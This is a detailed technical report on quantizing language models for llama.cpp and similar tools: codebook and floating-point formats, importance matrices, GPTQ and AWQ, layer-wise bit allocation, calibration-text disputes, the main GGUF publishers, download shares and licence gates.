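The codebook's 512 patterns and the 128 sign combinations that 7 bits can store give 65,536 possible groups of eight weights, the same number as eight separate 2-bit codes (4^8). With a codebook, the designers can choose patterns that resemble the groups found in real models, while separate codes use up many combinations on groups that rarely occur. Eight weights have 256 possible combinations of signs, and the file can represent only half of them, so some weights, ideally very small ones, are decoded with the wrong sign.

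An importance matrix only helps the publisher choose codes when making an I-quant file. The 74 bytes of an IQ2_XS super-block contain no importance data, and running the model doesn't require the matrix. Hugging Face's table of formats is therefore misleading where it describes the program as obtaining I-quant weights from a scale and an importance matrix.

Codebooks can make a model slower because the program has to look up every group in a fairly large table. *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, a proposal for alternative formats, reports that modern graphics cards handle this reasonably well but ordinary processors suffer a "massive performance penalty". Someone without a suitable graphics card may therefore prefer a K-quant, even if an I-quant of the same size is more accurate.

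The proposal also reports that non-linear quantization can match the accuracy of codebooks. This technique rounds each weight separately, to values with unequal gaps between them. Two of llama.cpp's existing I-quants, IQ4_NL and IQ4_XS, use it. Their 16 values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

### MXFP4 and NVFP4

Some developers now release models that are already at 4 bits, often in one of two floating-point formats. Both store each weight as a tiny floating-point number with one sign bit, two exponent bits and one bit for the fraction. *NVFP4 deep dive* lists the values this allows:

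0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6

The gaps are smaller near zero, as in non-linear quantization. A shared scale then stretches or shrinks the whole set to fit the block.

MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 weights and an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. *MXFP4 / MXFP8 Quantization* gives the block size as 8 + 32 × 4 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per weight. The scale can range from 2^−127 to 2^127, according to the documentation of MLLM, another program for running models, but neighbouring scales differ by a factor of two. In the earlier example of a block whose largest weight is 0.40, the ideal scale would map that weight to 6, which requires a scale of 0.40 ÷ 6, or about 0.067. The nearest powers of two are 0.0625, which clips the weight to 0.375, and 0.125, which leaves the values 4 and 6 unused.

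Nvidia's NVFP4 format stores weights in blocks of 16. Each block has an 8-bit floating-point scale, with eight possible values between one power of two and the next. Nvidia says the finer scales lower the overall rounding error and the smaller blocks can adapt better to tensors that mix large and small values. ZeroEntropy calculates that each block takes 8 + 16 × 4 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. NVFP4 also has a 32-bit scale that covers many blocks and adds almost nothing to the size.

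ggml already supported MXFP4 when richarddd (2026), in *ggml : add NVFP4 quantization type support*, proposed adding NVFP4 on 20 February. The maintainers merged the code on 11 March. Gerganov explained in the discussion that the main purpose was to load models already trained in NVFP4, "not to quantize models with it". The conversion script rearranges the existing codes and scales, and keeps the original bits where possible. Such a GGUF file is then a reformatted copy with no new rounding, even though it has only about 4.5 bits per weight.

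ggml packs four of Nvidia's blocks into one block of 64 weights. Gerganov considered blocks of 256, which would align better in memory, but not every tensor has dimensions divisible by 256. OpenAI's gpt-oss models had already caused this problem with MXFP4.

Errors in the scales can ruin a model's predictions. An early version of the code replaced the smallest scales with zero, which erased all the weights in the affected blocks and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, to 5.8 million. After richarddd fixed the bug, Qwen3-4B had a perplexity of 15.25 in NVFP4, compared with 15.81 in the slightly larger Q4_1 and 14.33 at 16 bits. This is one test on one small model, but it suggests NVFP4 is at least competitive with the older 4-bit formats.

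The merged code ran only on CPUs, and in the following days users reported NVFP4 releases that they could not convert. Local Model Watch's *ggml v1.1.0リリース* (2026) reports that the version of 25 November extended NVFP4 support to Apple's GPUs and fixed an overflow error on Nvidia's. Local Model Watch's *ggml v1.2.0リリース* (2026) describes new matrix functions, released on 4 December, that can apply separate scales to a whole tensor, to each channel or to each expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The functions support both NVFP4 and FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format.

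Other developers release 4-bit models with integer codes, and the old Q4_0 format has a new use in storing them. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits after quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding so that the model adapts to it. Converting such a model to standard Q4_0 can still change the weights. Suppose a block in the release has a step of 0.05 and a largest weight of 0.35, which is seven steps. Q4_0 would divide 0.35 by 8 and use a step of about 0.044, so a weight of 0.10 would become 0.0875.

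*Kimi K2.6 GGUF* stores the experts, the parts of the network that the model switches on selectively, in a version of Q4_0 modified to match Moonshot's values more closely. Everything else is in Q8_0. The file takes up 543.6 GiB and averages 4.549 bits per weight, which implies that the experts contain nearly 99% of the weights.

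## How publishers decide which weights keep more bits

A rounding error does the most harm in weights that multiply large inputs, and hardly matters where the input is nearly always close to zero. In *History and advances of quantization in llama cpp* (2025), a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, Kawrakow said he ran into this problem early, when finding the scales with the smallest squared error gave worse models than a rougher search that stopped partway. Squared error treats all weights alike, and he had used it mainly because it was easy to work with.

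A publisher can limit the rounding error in important weights in two ways. It can round more carefully within a format, so that those weights end up closest to their original values, or it can store the important tensors in a format with more bits. The second method makes the file larger unless other tensors get fewer bits.

### The importance matrix

llama.cpp's tool for more careful rounding is llama-imatrix. It works as follows:

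1. The publisher gives the tool a model, preferably at 16 bits, and a file of sample text (the calibration text).
2. The tool runs the model on the text. Whenever a tensor multiplies a set of inputs, the tool squares each input and adds it to a running total for that column of the tensor.
3. The average squared input becomes the importance of every weight in the column.
4. llama-quantize reads these values and looks for the scale that gives each block the smallest weighted error:

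Σ importance × (weight − stored weight)²

vLLM's *iMatrix Importance-Weighted Quantization* describes nearly the same formula for server formats. The squares have a simple justification. If the inputs vary independently around zero, this sum is the average squared error in the tensor's output.

Suppose a block has only two weights, 0.40 and 0.12, and the codes −1, 0 and 1. The typical input size is 1 for the first weight and 3 for the second, so their importances are 1 and 9.

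| Scale | 0.40 becomes | 0.12 becomes | Plain squared error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.130 |
| 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.064 | 0.071 |

Without weighting, the best scale is 0.40, which preserves the larger weight and sets the smaller one to zero. Weighting changes the best scale to 0.148, the average of the two weights when the smaller one counts nine times as much. The larger weight loses more than half its value, but the output is more accurate. For inputs of 1 and 3, the correct output is 0.76; the first scale produces 0.40 and the second produces 0.592.

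The matrix affects only the choice of scales and codes. It does not give any weight more bits, though people commonly think it does. One of them was bartowski, who quantizes models and had spread the mistake before posting a correction. bartowski had confused llama.cpp's matrix with an ExLlamaV2 feature that does decide how many bits to assign, and explained that llama.cpp does a fairly brute-force search for the scale that best restores the important weights.

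Kawrakow (ikawrakow) extended the matrix to the older formats, which lowered the perplexity of LLaMA 7B in Q4_0 from 6.12 to 6.03. The change also fixed a problem where Q4_1 and Q5_1 did worse than Q4_0 and Q5_0 on some models, despite using more bits.

Some tensors are quantized without the importance matrix. By default, llama.cpp collects no data for the output tensor, which turns the network's final state into a score for each token, because using the matrix there usually gives worse results. It also has no data for the token embedding table, which links each token to its starting values, because the program looks up rows in this table instead of multiplying it by inputs that could be measured. Tensors without importance data can't use some of the smallest formats. In *Qwen3.8 27B APEX GGUF*, mudler reports that the model's token embedding table can go down to IQ2_S but not to IQ2_XXS.

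### GPTQ and AWQ

GPTQ and AWQ, the two methods common on servers, also use calibration text to estimate which errors matter.

GPTQ tries to minimise the error in a tensor's output, as Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 4 Bits*, explain. If *e* is the error in each weight and *x* its input, the average squared error in one output is

average of (Σ eⱼxⱼ)² = Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢeⱼ × average of (xᵢxⱼ)

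The terms in which *i* and *j* are the same weight add up to llama.cpp's weighted error. The remaining terms cover pairs of inputs that tend to rise and fall together, which llama.cpp's matrix leaves out. GPTQ uses them to adjust later weights to offset earlier rounding errors. Suppose two weights, 0.14 and 0.13, always receive the same input, and the available values are multiples of 0.10. Rounding them separately gives 0.10 and 0.10, which add up to 0.20 instead of 0.27. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.10 and adds the missing 0.04 to the second, making it 0.17, which rounds to 0.20. The total is then 0.30, and the error falls from 0.07 to 0.03.

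AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) enlarges the weights in important columns before rounding and shrinks their inputs by the same factor. In the Q4_0 block with a step of 0.05, a weight of 0.12 became 0.10. If AWQ doubles the weight to 0.24, it rounds to 0.25. The halved input makes it act like 0.125, so the error falls from 0.02 to 0.005. But if the factor is so large that the enlarged weight becomes the largest in its block, the step grows and the other weights in the block are rounded more coarsely.

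FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B INT4 AWQ GPTQ*, a release that combines AWQ and GPTQ, shrinks the inputs without adding to the model's size or running time by merging the reciprocal factors into the weights of an earlier normalisation step. AWQ's factors can also go into a GGUF file. Qwen suggests either these factors or an importance matrix to users who find the rounding errors too large.

vLLM compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits, with one scale for every 128 weights:

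| Method | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 6.24 |
| Plain rounding | 6.96 |
| GPTQ | 6.92 |
| AWQ | 6.89 |
| Importance matrix | 6.85 |
| GPTQ and importance matrix | 6.83 |

Even the best combination removes less than a fifth of the damage from plain rounding. The table is from vLLM's documentation for its own version of the importance matrix and covers only one model, so it is weak evidence of how the methods rank.

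The choice of method can matter more on difficult tasks. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested several models on six reasoning and coding benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, plain rounding lowered the average score by 11.3 points and GPTQ by 0.9, while AWQ scored slightly above the original. At 3 bits, GPTQ lowered it by 5.4 points and AWQ by 26.8. With the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 at 3 bits, however, GPTQ lowered it by 9.7 points and AWQ by 1.6. Each benchmark had at most 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the reversal at 3 bits is too large to dismiss and suggests that neither method is reliably better.

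### Giving some tensors more bits

llama.cpp's standard recipes give some tensors more bits than others, and publishers can replace these recipes with their own rules. Debian's manual page lists a `--tensor-type` option that sets the format of any tensor by name.

Each layer of a typical model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Kawrakow ranked the value tensor in the attention part as the highest priority for extra bits, then the attention output, then `ffn_down`, the last tensor in the feed-forward part. He added that `ffn_down` seems to matter less in recent models.

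mudler measured this directly on Qwen3.8-27B. The test lowered one group of tensors at a time from Q6_K to Q3_K, and divided the increase in KL divergence by the gigabytes saved. (KL divergence measures how far a copy's next-token probabilities are from the original's, and zero means they are identical.) The output tensor was the most expensive to compress, and the embedding table the cheapest. They have the same dimensions, yet the damage per gigabyte was 15 times greater for the output tensor. Compressing the feed-forward tensors near the two ends of the network cost about 2.6 times as much per gigabyte as compressing those in the middle.

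AtomicChat's *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* reached similar conclusions about the same model by building ten layouts of one file. Four of them show the pattern:

| Layout | Size | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer the same | 16.8 GB | 0.0158 |
| More bits for `ffn_down` in every layer | 17.8 GB | 0.0119 |
| More bits for 16 layers at the two ends | 17.8 GB | 0.0098 |
| More bits for 24 layers | 18.6 GB | 0.0074 |

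Of the two 17.8 GB files in the table, the one that gives the extra bits to the ends of the network has 17% lower divergence. AtomicChat writes that moving bits around removes half the divergence at the same file size, but the last file in the table is 1.8 GB larger than the first, so comparing those two is less fair.

mudler then used the measured sensitivities to decide how many bits each tensor should get, and compared the results with a more ordinary layout that gives each kind of tensor a fixed format. The bits per weight below are calculated from the file sizes.

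| Size | Bits per weight | KL divergence compared with the ordinary layout |
|---|---|---|
| 17.65 GB | 5.2 | 14% worse |
| 15.17 GB | 4.5 | About the same |
| 13.49 GB | 4.0 | 25% better |
| 10.79 GB | 3.2 | 22% better |

Quantizing to 5 bits does so little damage that a better layout has little room to improve the result, so mudler published only the two smaller sizes. Because Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual mix of attention types, mudler also warns that its sensitivities may not apply to other models.

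Unsloth's Dynamic files are the best-known example of choosing formats by layer. The first version worked only on mixture-of-experts models, including a widely publicised "1.58-bit" DeepSeek R1. Kawrakow questioned how new the method was, saying that llama.cpp already had a rule for keeping the attention tensors of such models at 4 bits. He said the rule failed on R1 because the tensors had slightly different names, and that three lines of code would have fixed it.

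In April 2025, Unsloth (2025) announced Dynamic 2.0, which can vary the format of every layer it quantizes and uses a different combination of formats for each model. For example, it compresses different layers in Google's Gemma 3 than in Meta's Llama 4. Unsloth compared its new Gemma 3 files with a baseline made with a standard importance matrix and found a modest gain. The 4-bit file had 5% less KL divergence but was 1.5% larger.

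Unsloth released Dynamic 3.0 in August 2026 with Qwen3.8-27B, revising the layer selection and the calibration text. It reports that its smaller files match the original model's most likely next token up to 10 percentage points more often than rival files of the same size. The improvement was small for larger files, so Unsloth still uses its 2.0 method for those.

Rival publishers' tests show closer results. AtomicChat measured its own and other publishers' files on the same text. Its files did slightly better at most sizes, but Unsloth's did better at around 18 GB. *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, an independent comparison by localbench, found Unsloth and bartowski in the lead, with neither ahead at every size.

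Some developers want software to choose the formats. EAddario (2025) proposed a function for llama.cpp that takes a target file size, estimates the error of each tensor in every available format, and looks for the combination with the smallest total error. ISTA-DASLab, a research group in Austria, made *Qwen3.8 27B GSQ RCO GGUF* by quantizing each tensor in every candidate format with a method that learns the codes and scales together, then searching for the best combination within a size limit. At 3.5 bits per weight, the group's file scored 3.3 points higher than Unsloth's on AIME25, a 30-question mathematics test, and 0.5 points lower on a science test. The AIME25 difference equals one question. The group's advantage was larger at 2.5 bits, which fits mudler's finding that the layout matters most in small files.

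### The dispute over calibration text

An importance matrix depends on the text that the publisher runs through the model. Many quantizers have used Wikipedia. One told cosmojg, in *What settings are you using for this iMatrix quant?*, that they always used the same Wikipedia file, in 3,000 chunks of 32 tokens. AtomicChat uses a much larger and more varied text of nearly 5 million tokens. About 25% is tool use and agent tasks, 18% code, 15% reasoning and 14% multilingual text. Another 10% covers almost every token in the model's vocabulary.

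In 2025, Unsloth argued that calibrating copies on Wikipedia text makes them look better than they are. Most published tests also measured perplexity or KL divergence on Wikipedia articles, which gave those copies an advantage. Unsloth added that plain articles are poorly suited to calibrating chat models, which expect special markers around each message. To keep its comparison fair, it calibrated both its files and the standard ones on Wikipedia text when measuring KL divergence.

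The same objection can apply to Unsloth. It refined the calibration text for Dynamic 3.0 for coding agents, chat and multilingual use, which may inflate its files' scores on tests of those abilities. Unsloth has three replies. First, it uses the calibration text only to guide the rounding, never to train the model. Second, it tested the files on text left out of the calibration set, including Wikipedia articles, code and 300 prompts drawn from coding-agent, mathematics and other benchmarks. For each prompt, it compared the copy's next 32 tokens with the original's. Third, it has published the importance matrix, so others can test it.

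The first reply is a good argument against the claim that the copies memorise answers. A tensor with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million weights but only 4,096 importance values, too few to hold much of the calibration text. The 300 prompts are weaker evidence because many come from the same fields as that text, even if the exact examples are new. The Wikipedia test is more informative, since Unsloth did not design the 3.0 text for encyclopedia articles. Unsloth's smaller 3.0 files did clearly better on this test than its 2.0 files, which suggests that the improvement is not limited to code and chat.

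Some users think calibration can damage skills that the calibration text doesn't cover well. In *Why Imatrix versions are worsening code?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user claimed that copies made with an importance matrix wrote worse code, and blamed calibration text that contained code without any instructions. Another participant pointed out that tiny numerical differences can make two copies give different answers even with the same random seed, and recommended generating 100 answers with different seeds and counting the correct ones. The complaint is hard to evaluate without a larger test.

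The amount of compression explains much of the disagreement. Bartowski tested calibration texts on seven models in *New imatrix dataset* and found that the choice of text had little predictable effect above about 4 bits per weight. Sukthanker and colleagues found that the choice hardly mattered at 4 bits but became decisive at 2, where it affected generated answers far more than question-answering scores. Better performance on text like the calibration text helps people who will use the copy for that kind of work, but it makes a small copy's test results a poor guide to other uses.

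The choice of test text can change a copy's measured quality even when calibration should have no effect. In a Q8_0 copy of Gemma 4 31B, localbench measured almost seven times as much KL divergence on long documents as on science questions. A publisher could therefore make a file look better by testing it only on easy text.

### Models released at low precision

All the methods so far start with a finished model, so they are called post-training quantization. A developer can instead use quantization-aware training, which prepares the model for rounding during training. The model calculates its answers with rounded weights, while the training program keeps a more precise copy of each weight. A small change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so rounding has no useful slope for the program to follow. The program therefore treats rounding as if it made no difference when it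 works out how to adjust the precise copy. Over many steps, the weights settle at values that still work well after rounding.

Google trained versions of Gemma 3 to compensate for rounded weights and published them in Q4_0. Unsloth tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 67.07% in Q4_0 and 67.15% at 16 bits, while the 27-billion-parameter model scored 70.64% and 71.5%. Training can therefore make up for a lot of crude rounding, at least on this test.

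Few volunteers could run full quantization-aware training on a large model. Sukthanker and colleagues estimate that for Llama 3.1 8B it needs 112 GB of memory for the weights and training data structures, while the 4-bit weights take only 4 GB. A less demanding compromise is to quantize the model first, freeze the codes, and train only the scales or the codebook so that the model imitates the original.

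Quantization-aware training also makes quantizing harder to distinguish from fine-tuning. It can move the weights away from the original model's if that improves the answers, so the quantized model can have a high KL divergence from the original without being less capable.

Some developers publish only the low-precision version. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with most of their weights in MXFP4, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with its experts in a 4-bit integer format. Community quantization can shrink such a model much less than it can shrink a 16-bit release. The next table assumes that every weight uses the format named and that the low-precision release averages 4.25 bits.

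| Copy | Saving on a 16-bit release | Saving on a 4.25-bit release |
|---|---|---|
| Q4_K | 72% | None (6% larger) |
| Q3_K | 79% | 19% |
| IQ2_XS | 86% | 46% |
| IQ1_S | 90% | 63% |

According to Unsloth, its 1-bit file of Qwen3.8-27B is 89% smaller than the 16-bit original, but its 1-bit file of Kimi K3 is only 62% smaller than Moonshot's release. The smaller reduction for K3 makes sense if Moonshot released it at about 4 bits, as it did K2.6. Publishers can still compress the parts that a developer left at 16 bits, but in Kimi K2.6 these are only about 1% of the weights. When the original is already at about 4 bits, a 4-bit GGUF copy is useful mainly because it runs in llama.cpp.

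Ternary models leave even less room to save bits, because each weight is just −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. Three equally likely values need log₂3, or about 1.585 bits, and a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds 0.125, for a total of 1.71 bits per weight. Prism ML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B* gives the same figure for a model the company built from Qwen3.6-27B. The GGUF version is larger, at about 7.2 GB according to *Bonsai 27B gguf*, a page for the 1-bit model in the same family. That size is consistent with a format that uses a full 2 bits for each ternary value, plus the scale.

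Community copies of these models mostly help with compatibility. vinpix's *Ternary-Bonsai-8B for llama.cpp* repackages a smaller Bonsai model for that program and includes a version for ordinary processors in TQ2_0, a ternary format. lmstudio-community's *Bonsai 27B GGUF* republishes the 1-bit model in the same format.

Prism ML also offers the 27B ternary model expanded to 16 bits, for software that can't read the packed format. Featherless' *Ternary Bonsai 27B unpacked* (2026) notes that this version loses the memory savings. It would take about 54 GB and contain no more detail than the 7.2 GB file. Someone who mistook it for an ordinary 16-bit release and made a Q4_K_M copy would get a file of about 16.5 GB, more than twice the size of the ternary file and no more accurate.

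## Who makes the copies and how quickly they appear

Anyone can run llama-quantize, but most people who use a quantized model download one that someone else made. A fairly small group of publishers supplies the best-known copies.

| Publisher | Who is behind it | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
| TheBloke | One person | Popular models, from 2023 to early 2024 |
| bartowski | One person, with ties to LM Studio | Major releases and some little-known models |
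| lmstudio-community | LM Studio, a desktop program for running models | Models for the program's users |
| Unsloth | A company that makes software for running and fine-tuning models | Major releases, in many sizes |
| ggml-org | The llama.cpp team, now at Hugging Face | New models that llama.cpp supports, in a few sizes |
| mlx-community | An online community | Models for Apple computers |
| Featherless | A company that hosts open-weight models | Nearly everything |
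| mradermacher | Volunteers | Nearly everything |

### How the publishers differ

TheBloke was the best-known quantizer until the account stopped publishing new models in early 2024. There seems to be no reliable public explanation. The existing files stayed online, and well over a year later *Choosing a GGUF Model*, an article from the newsletter The Kaitchup, described TheBloke as still widely used. The article names Unsloth and bartowski as the prominent publishers now.

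bartowski quantizes models alongside a day job. The profile on Hugging Face in November 2025 gave bartowski's occupation as research engineer at the AI company Arcee and "official model curator" for LM Studio. The two most recent uploads at the time, about an hour apart, were copies of aquif-3.5-8B-Think and pydevmini1, neither of them from a major developer. Because of the curator role, bartowski and lmstudio-community are probably not fully independent publishers, which matters when counting how many separate parties hold a model.

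Unsloth concentrates on major releases and publishes each in a wide range of sizes. The Kaitchup article reports 25 GGUF versions of Qwen3 8B and 26 of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B-GGUF* repository holds 1.86 TB of files, more than seven times the roughly 244 GB that the model needs at 16 bits. Its only contributor has made 128 recorded changes to it.

ggml-org publishes far fewer files. For Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model that Alibaba released in December 2026, it offered three sizes, while Unsloth covered everything from 1 to 8 bits. Three sizes are enough to give users a working copy from the people who wrote the program.

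Featherless copies little-known models. A list of 22 of its repositories on Hugging Face includes a small Llama model for parsing text messages, a Gemma model fine-tuned on mental-health questions and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model modified to stop it refusing requests. The most popular had 121 downloads, and a few had no download figure. One entry is a copy of a model that Unsloth had already republished. mradermacher is similarly unselective and takes requests for models to copy.

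Most of the models that such publishers copy will attract very little interest. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected data on every public repository on Hugging Face in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and at least 300 MiB, only 66,909 (7%) had two or more likes. Famous models have plenty of copies anyway, but unselective copying may produce the only copy of an obscure model outside its developer's account.

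None of these publishers appears to charge for the files, so the work must be funded some other way. Hugging Face employs the llama.cpp team. Unsloth's guides recommend the company's own desktop program, and hosting companies such as Featherless presumably publish copies as advertising. The supply of free copies therefore depends on a handful of employers who find it useful, though not much on any one of them, since other publishers took over when TheBloke stopped.

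### Automation and tools for everyone else

Scripts do most of the work of making these copies. A page from the security company Palo Alto Networks lists ten files that bartowski uploaded for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from IQ2_XS to Q3_K_M, each uploaded separately with huggingface_hub, a Python library for moving files to and from Hugging Face. All 22 Featherless repositories are dated 1 July 2025 and have names that follow one pattern (the original owner, the model's name and "GGUF"), which also suggests that a script was used.

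An upload date may not show when a copy first appeared. The record for bartowski's copy is from May 2026, but people were running Unsloth's copy of the same model on laptops in mid-April. Either bartowski was about a month behind or these files replaced earlier ones, and the dates alone don't show which.

People who don't want to write a script can make quantized copies in a browser with GGUF-my-repo, a Hugging Face page. Coding agents now make this even easier. Qwen's page for Qwen4-35B-A3B has a prompt that users can paste into an agent to have it create a 4-bit version on Hugging Face's computers, upload it to a new repository, load it from there and report how much memory it needs. Users don't need suitable hardware, and they don't have to know what a scale or a block is.

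As a result, almost any user of the site could publish copies. Established quantizers mostly add speed, testing, better choices about which tensors get more bits, and a recognised name.

### The release of Qwen4-35B-A3B

Gerganov published llama.cpp two weeks after Meta released LLaMA. With Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first GGUF copies seem to have come out together with the announcement.

The exact times are partly uncertain. らぼまる's *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 MoEで高速推論* (2026), a Japanese news item, dates the model's page to 11:45 on 3 December, presumably in Japanese time. That may be when Qwen created the repository rather than when it made it public. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) announced the model on Hugging Face's blog on 4 December. Local Model Watch's *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026) followed at 13:10 the same day, and the site's companion article, *Unsloth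 v0.1.927-beta公開* (2026), appeared a minute later. Local Model Watch labels its times as UTC, but the times in its image file names are nine hours earlier, so the labelled times are almost certainly Japanese too. The table converts all times to UTC on that assumption.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December, 02:45 | Time given for Qwen's page on Hugging Face |
| 4 December | Hugging Face's announcement, with a command for running ggml-org's copy |
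| 4 December, by 04:10 | ggml-org's Q4_K_M, Q6_K and Q8_0 files available; a 4-bit, text-only copy from mlx-community; a user's report of Unsloth's GGUF files |
| 4 December, by 04:11 | New version of Unsloth's software that runs Qwen4 in GGUF |
| 4 December, by 09:27 | llama.cpp 1.1.1, with support for Qwen4 |
| During 4 December | Unsloth's full range of sizes, from 1 to 8 bits |

The times after "by" are when somebody reported an event, so the event came earlier. Even if Qwen's page was public from 02:45 on 3 December, three sizes of GGUF file were public within about 25 and a half hours. More likely, there was no gap, because the announcement already contained the command for ggml-org's copy. Qwen's *Collections* lists an FP8 version that Qwen published on 4 December. At least four organisations (Qwen, ggml-org, mlx-community and Unsloth) had versions of the model on Hugging Face before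 the end of that day.

llama.cpp had a head start. Alibaba had already used the Qwen4 architecture in an earlier model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so the code for the calculation existed. Local Model Watch reports that the change for Qwen4-35B-A3B added the chat template, the vocabulary and a parser for the model's output. This is much less work than supporting a new architecture from scratch.

Amazon released Ergo, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). Three days later, llama.cpp 1.1.1 could convert it, which is quick for a model that very few people can run at home. The conversion code may have been available sooner, since llama.cpp's developers publish changes between numbered versions.

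Copies made quickly can contain faults that people find only later. Qwen's documentation for Qwen4 warns that the release's chat template is included for backward compatibility and may produce different token IDs from the reference code. Anyone who converted the model on the first day had to handle that difference correctly. llama.cpp 1.1.1 fixed a fault that had silently corrupted the expert weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models during conversion. The fix does not repair files that were already converted, and Local Model Watch advises people who have them to make them again.

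### Early access

Developers help some publishers prepare in advance. Unsloth thanked Qwen for "day zero access", which could mean access before the release or only on the day. The amount of finished work suggests access before the release. On 4 December, Unsloth already had GGUF files that need between 9.8 and 40.5 GB of memory for the weights, a separate copy in MLX format, advice on which file suits which machine, and test results for image input. It had also reproduced a server error on three computers. Making the smallest files normally requires running the model over a calibration text first.

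Unsloth was probably not the only developer with early access to the model. Hugging Face's announcement listed Transformers, llama.cpp, vLLM, SGLang and MLX as supporting it from the first day. The developers of these programs could have written much of the code from a description of the architecture or from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but they would have needed the weights, or at least a small test version, to check that the code worked.

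The arrangement gives the developer copies that work on launch day, when most people form their first impression of a model, and lets the publisher release its files before rivals do. It also means that several outside organisations may hold the weights before the public does. This matters mainly if a developer cancels a release at the last moment, say because a late safety test went badly, since it would then have to trust each of those organisations to delete their copies.

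### What share of downloads goes to copies

The best figures on the publishers' reach come from Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They used download records from June 2020 to August 2025 from Hugging Face, where four of the nine authors work. To avoid counting automatic processes as people, they counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models were less than half of those on the site but accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The total was 2.2 billion downloads.

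Old models still caused trouble. Some software fetches the same outdated model again and again as part of its automatic tests, without anybody using it. For their estimates of recent popularity, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. These are some of the largest shares for models created between August 2024 and August 2025:

| Publisher | Share of downloads | What it publishes |
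|---|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | 16.4% | Copies for LM Studio |
| DeepSeek | 9.6% | Its own models |
| comfy | 5.4% | Copies for ComfyUI, a program for generating images and video |
| Qwen | 4.6% | Its own models |
| mlx-community | 2.6% | Copies for Apple's MLX |

lmstudio-community had more downloads than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. Its users can download models from inside the LM Studio program, which probably explains much of this. Neither Unsloth nor bartowski made the top ten, where the lowest share was 2.2%, so the publishers that enthusiasts discuss most were not the ones that reached the most people, at least in that year.

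Longpre and colleagues put the combined share of the three repackagers at "over 22%", and the separate figures add up to 24.4%. Both figures are too high for copied language models alone, because comfy mostly repackages image and video models. Without comfy, the total is 19%.

These shares credit each download to whoever hosts the file. For some of their other results, the researchers credited downloads to the developer of the original model, so a download from lmstudio-community counts towards Qwen or Meta. Crediting the host is better for finding out who distributes models, and crediting the developer is better for finding out whose models people use.

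The study also has a direct measure of quantization. Trained annotators examined the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 models in all, which made up about half of all downloads. Quantized models accounted for the following shares of downloads in this sample:

| Year | Share |
|---|---|
| 2022 and earlier | 0.0% |
| 2023 | 1.1% |
| 2024 | 3.8% |
| 2025 (to August) | 12.2% |

The share roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025. The fivefold increase described in the paper's summary compares 2025 with all earlier years combined.

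In 2025, quantized models had 12.2% of downloads in a sample of the most popular models, while lmstudio-community alone had 16.4% of downloads of new models across the whole site. These are shares of different totals, so they don't conflict. The sample is likely to miss many quantized copies, because users spread their downloads of a popular model over dozens of repositories, few of which reach the weekly top 200. But 4-bit copies of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B were among the ten most downloaded new models on the site. Both were for MLC, software that can run models in a web browser.

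The numbers have probably grown since. Unsloth reported more than 5.1 million downloads of its Qwen3.8 files over five days in August 2026. This figure is self-reported and may count the same person several times, so it can't be compared with Longpre and colleagues' totals. Likes can't replace download counts either, because Wu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the two (0.36), and quantized models followed different patterns on each measure. Download counts also don't measure how many copies people still have.

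### Licences and access gates

A licence sets the terms for using a model. An access gate is a form on Hugging Face that users have to complete before downloading the model. Some gates only require users to accept conditions, while others also require personal information. Copies usually keep the original model's licence but often have no gate.

Unsloth generally labels its copies with the developer's licence. Its *Qwen4-35B-A3B-GGUF* has the same label as the original, Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. Unsloth also does this when developers write their own licences. Its *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a copy of a Meta model, is labelled "muse-model-license", and its *GLM-5.3-GGUF* is labelled "glm-5.3". A model's licence normally still applies after quantization, with or without the label.

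The reliability of a licence label depends on the person who fills it in. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, models with no documented licence accounted for 31.2% of downloads in 2025, compared with 17.3% up to 2022. These figures cover originals as well as copies. A GGUF file can also lose its licence information when it leaves Hugging Face, because the format's licence field is optional.

Gated models are less common. Those that required users to accept conditions made up 2.4% of the sampled downloads in 2025, and those that also required personal information made up another 1.2%. Meta's Llama models are the best-known examples. Qwen4-35B-A3B has no gate for its copies to bypass.

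On Hugging Face, a gate applies only to the repository it is set on. If a quantizer completes Meta's form, downloads a Llama model and uploads a converted copy to a new repository, anyone can download the copy, including people whom Meta has refused access to the original, unless the quantizer gates it too. People who download the copy are still subject to Meta's licence, but they may never have seen it, and Meta has no record of who they are.

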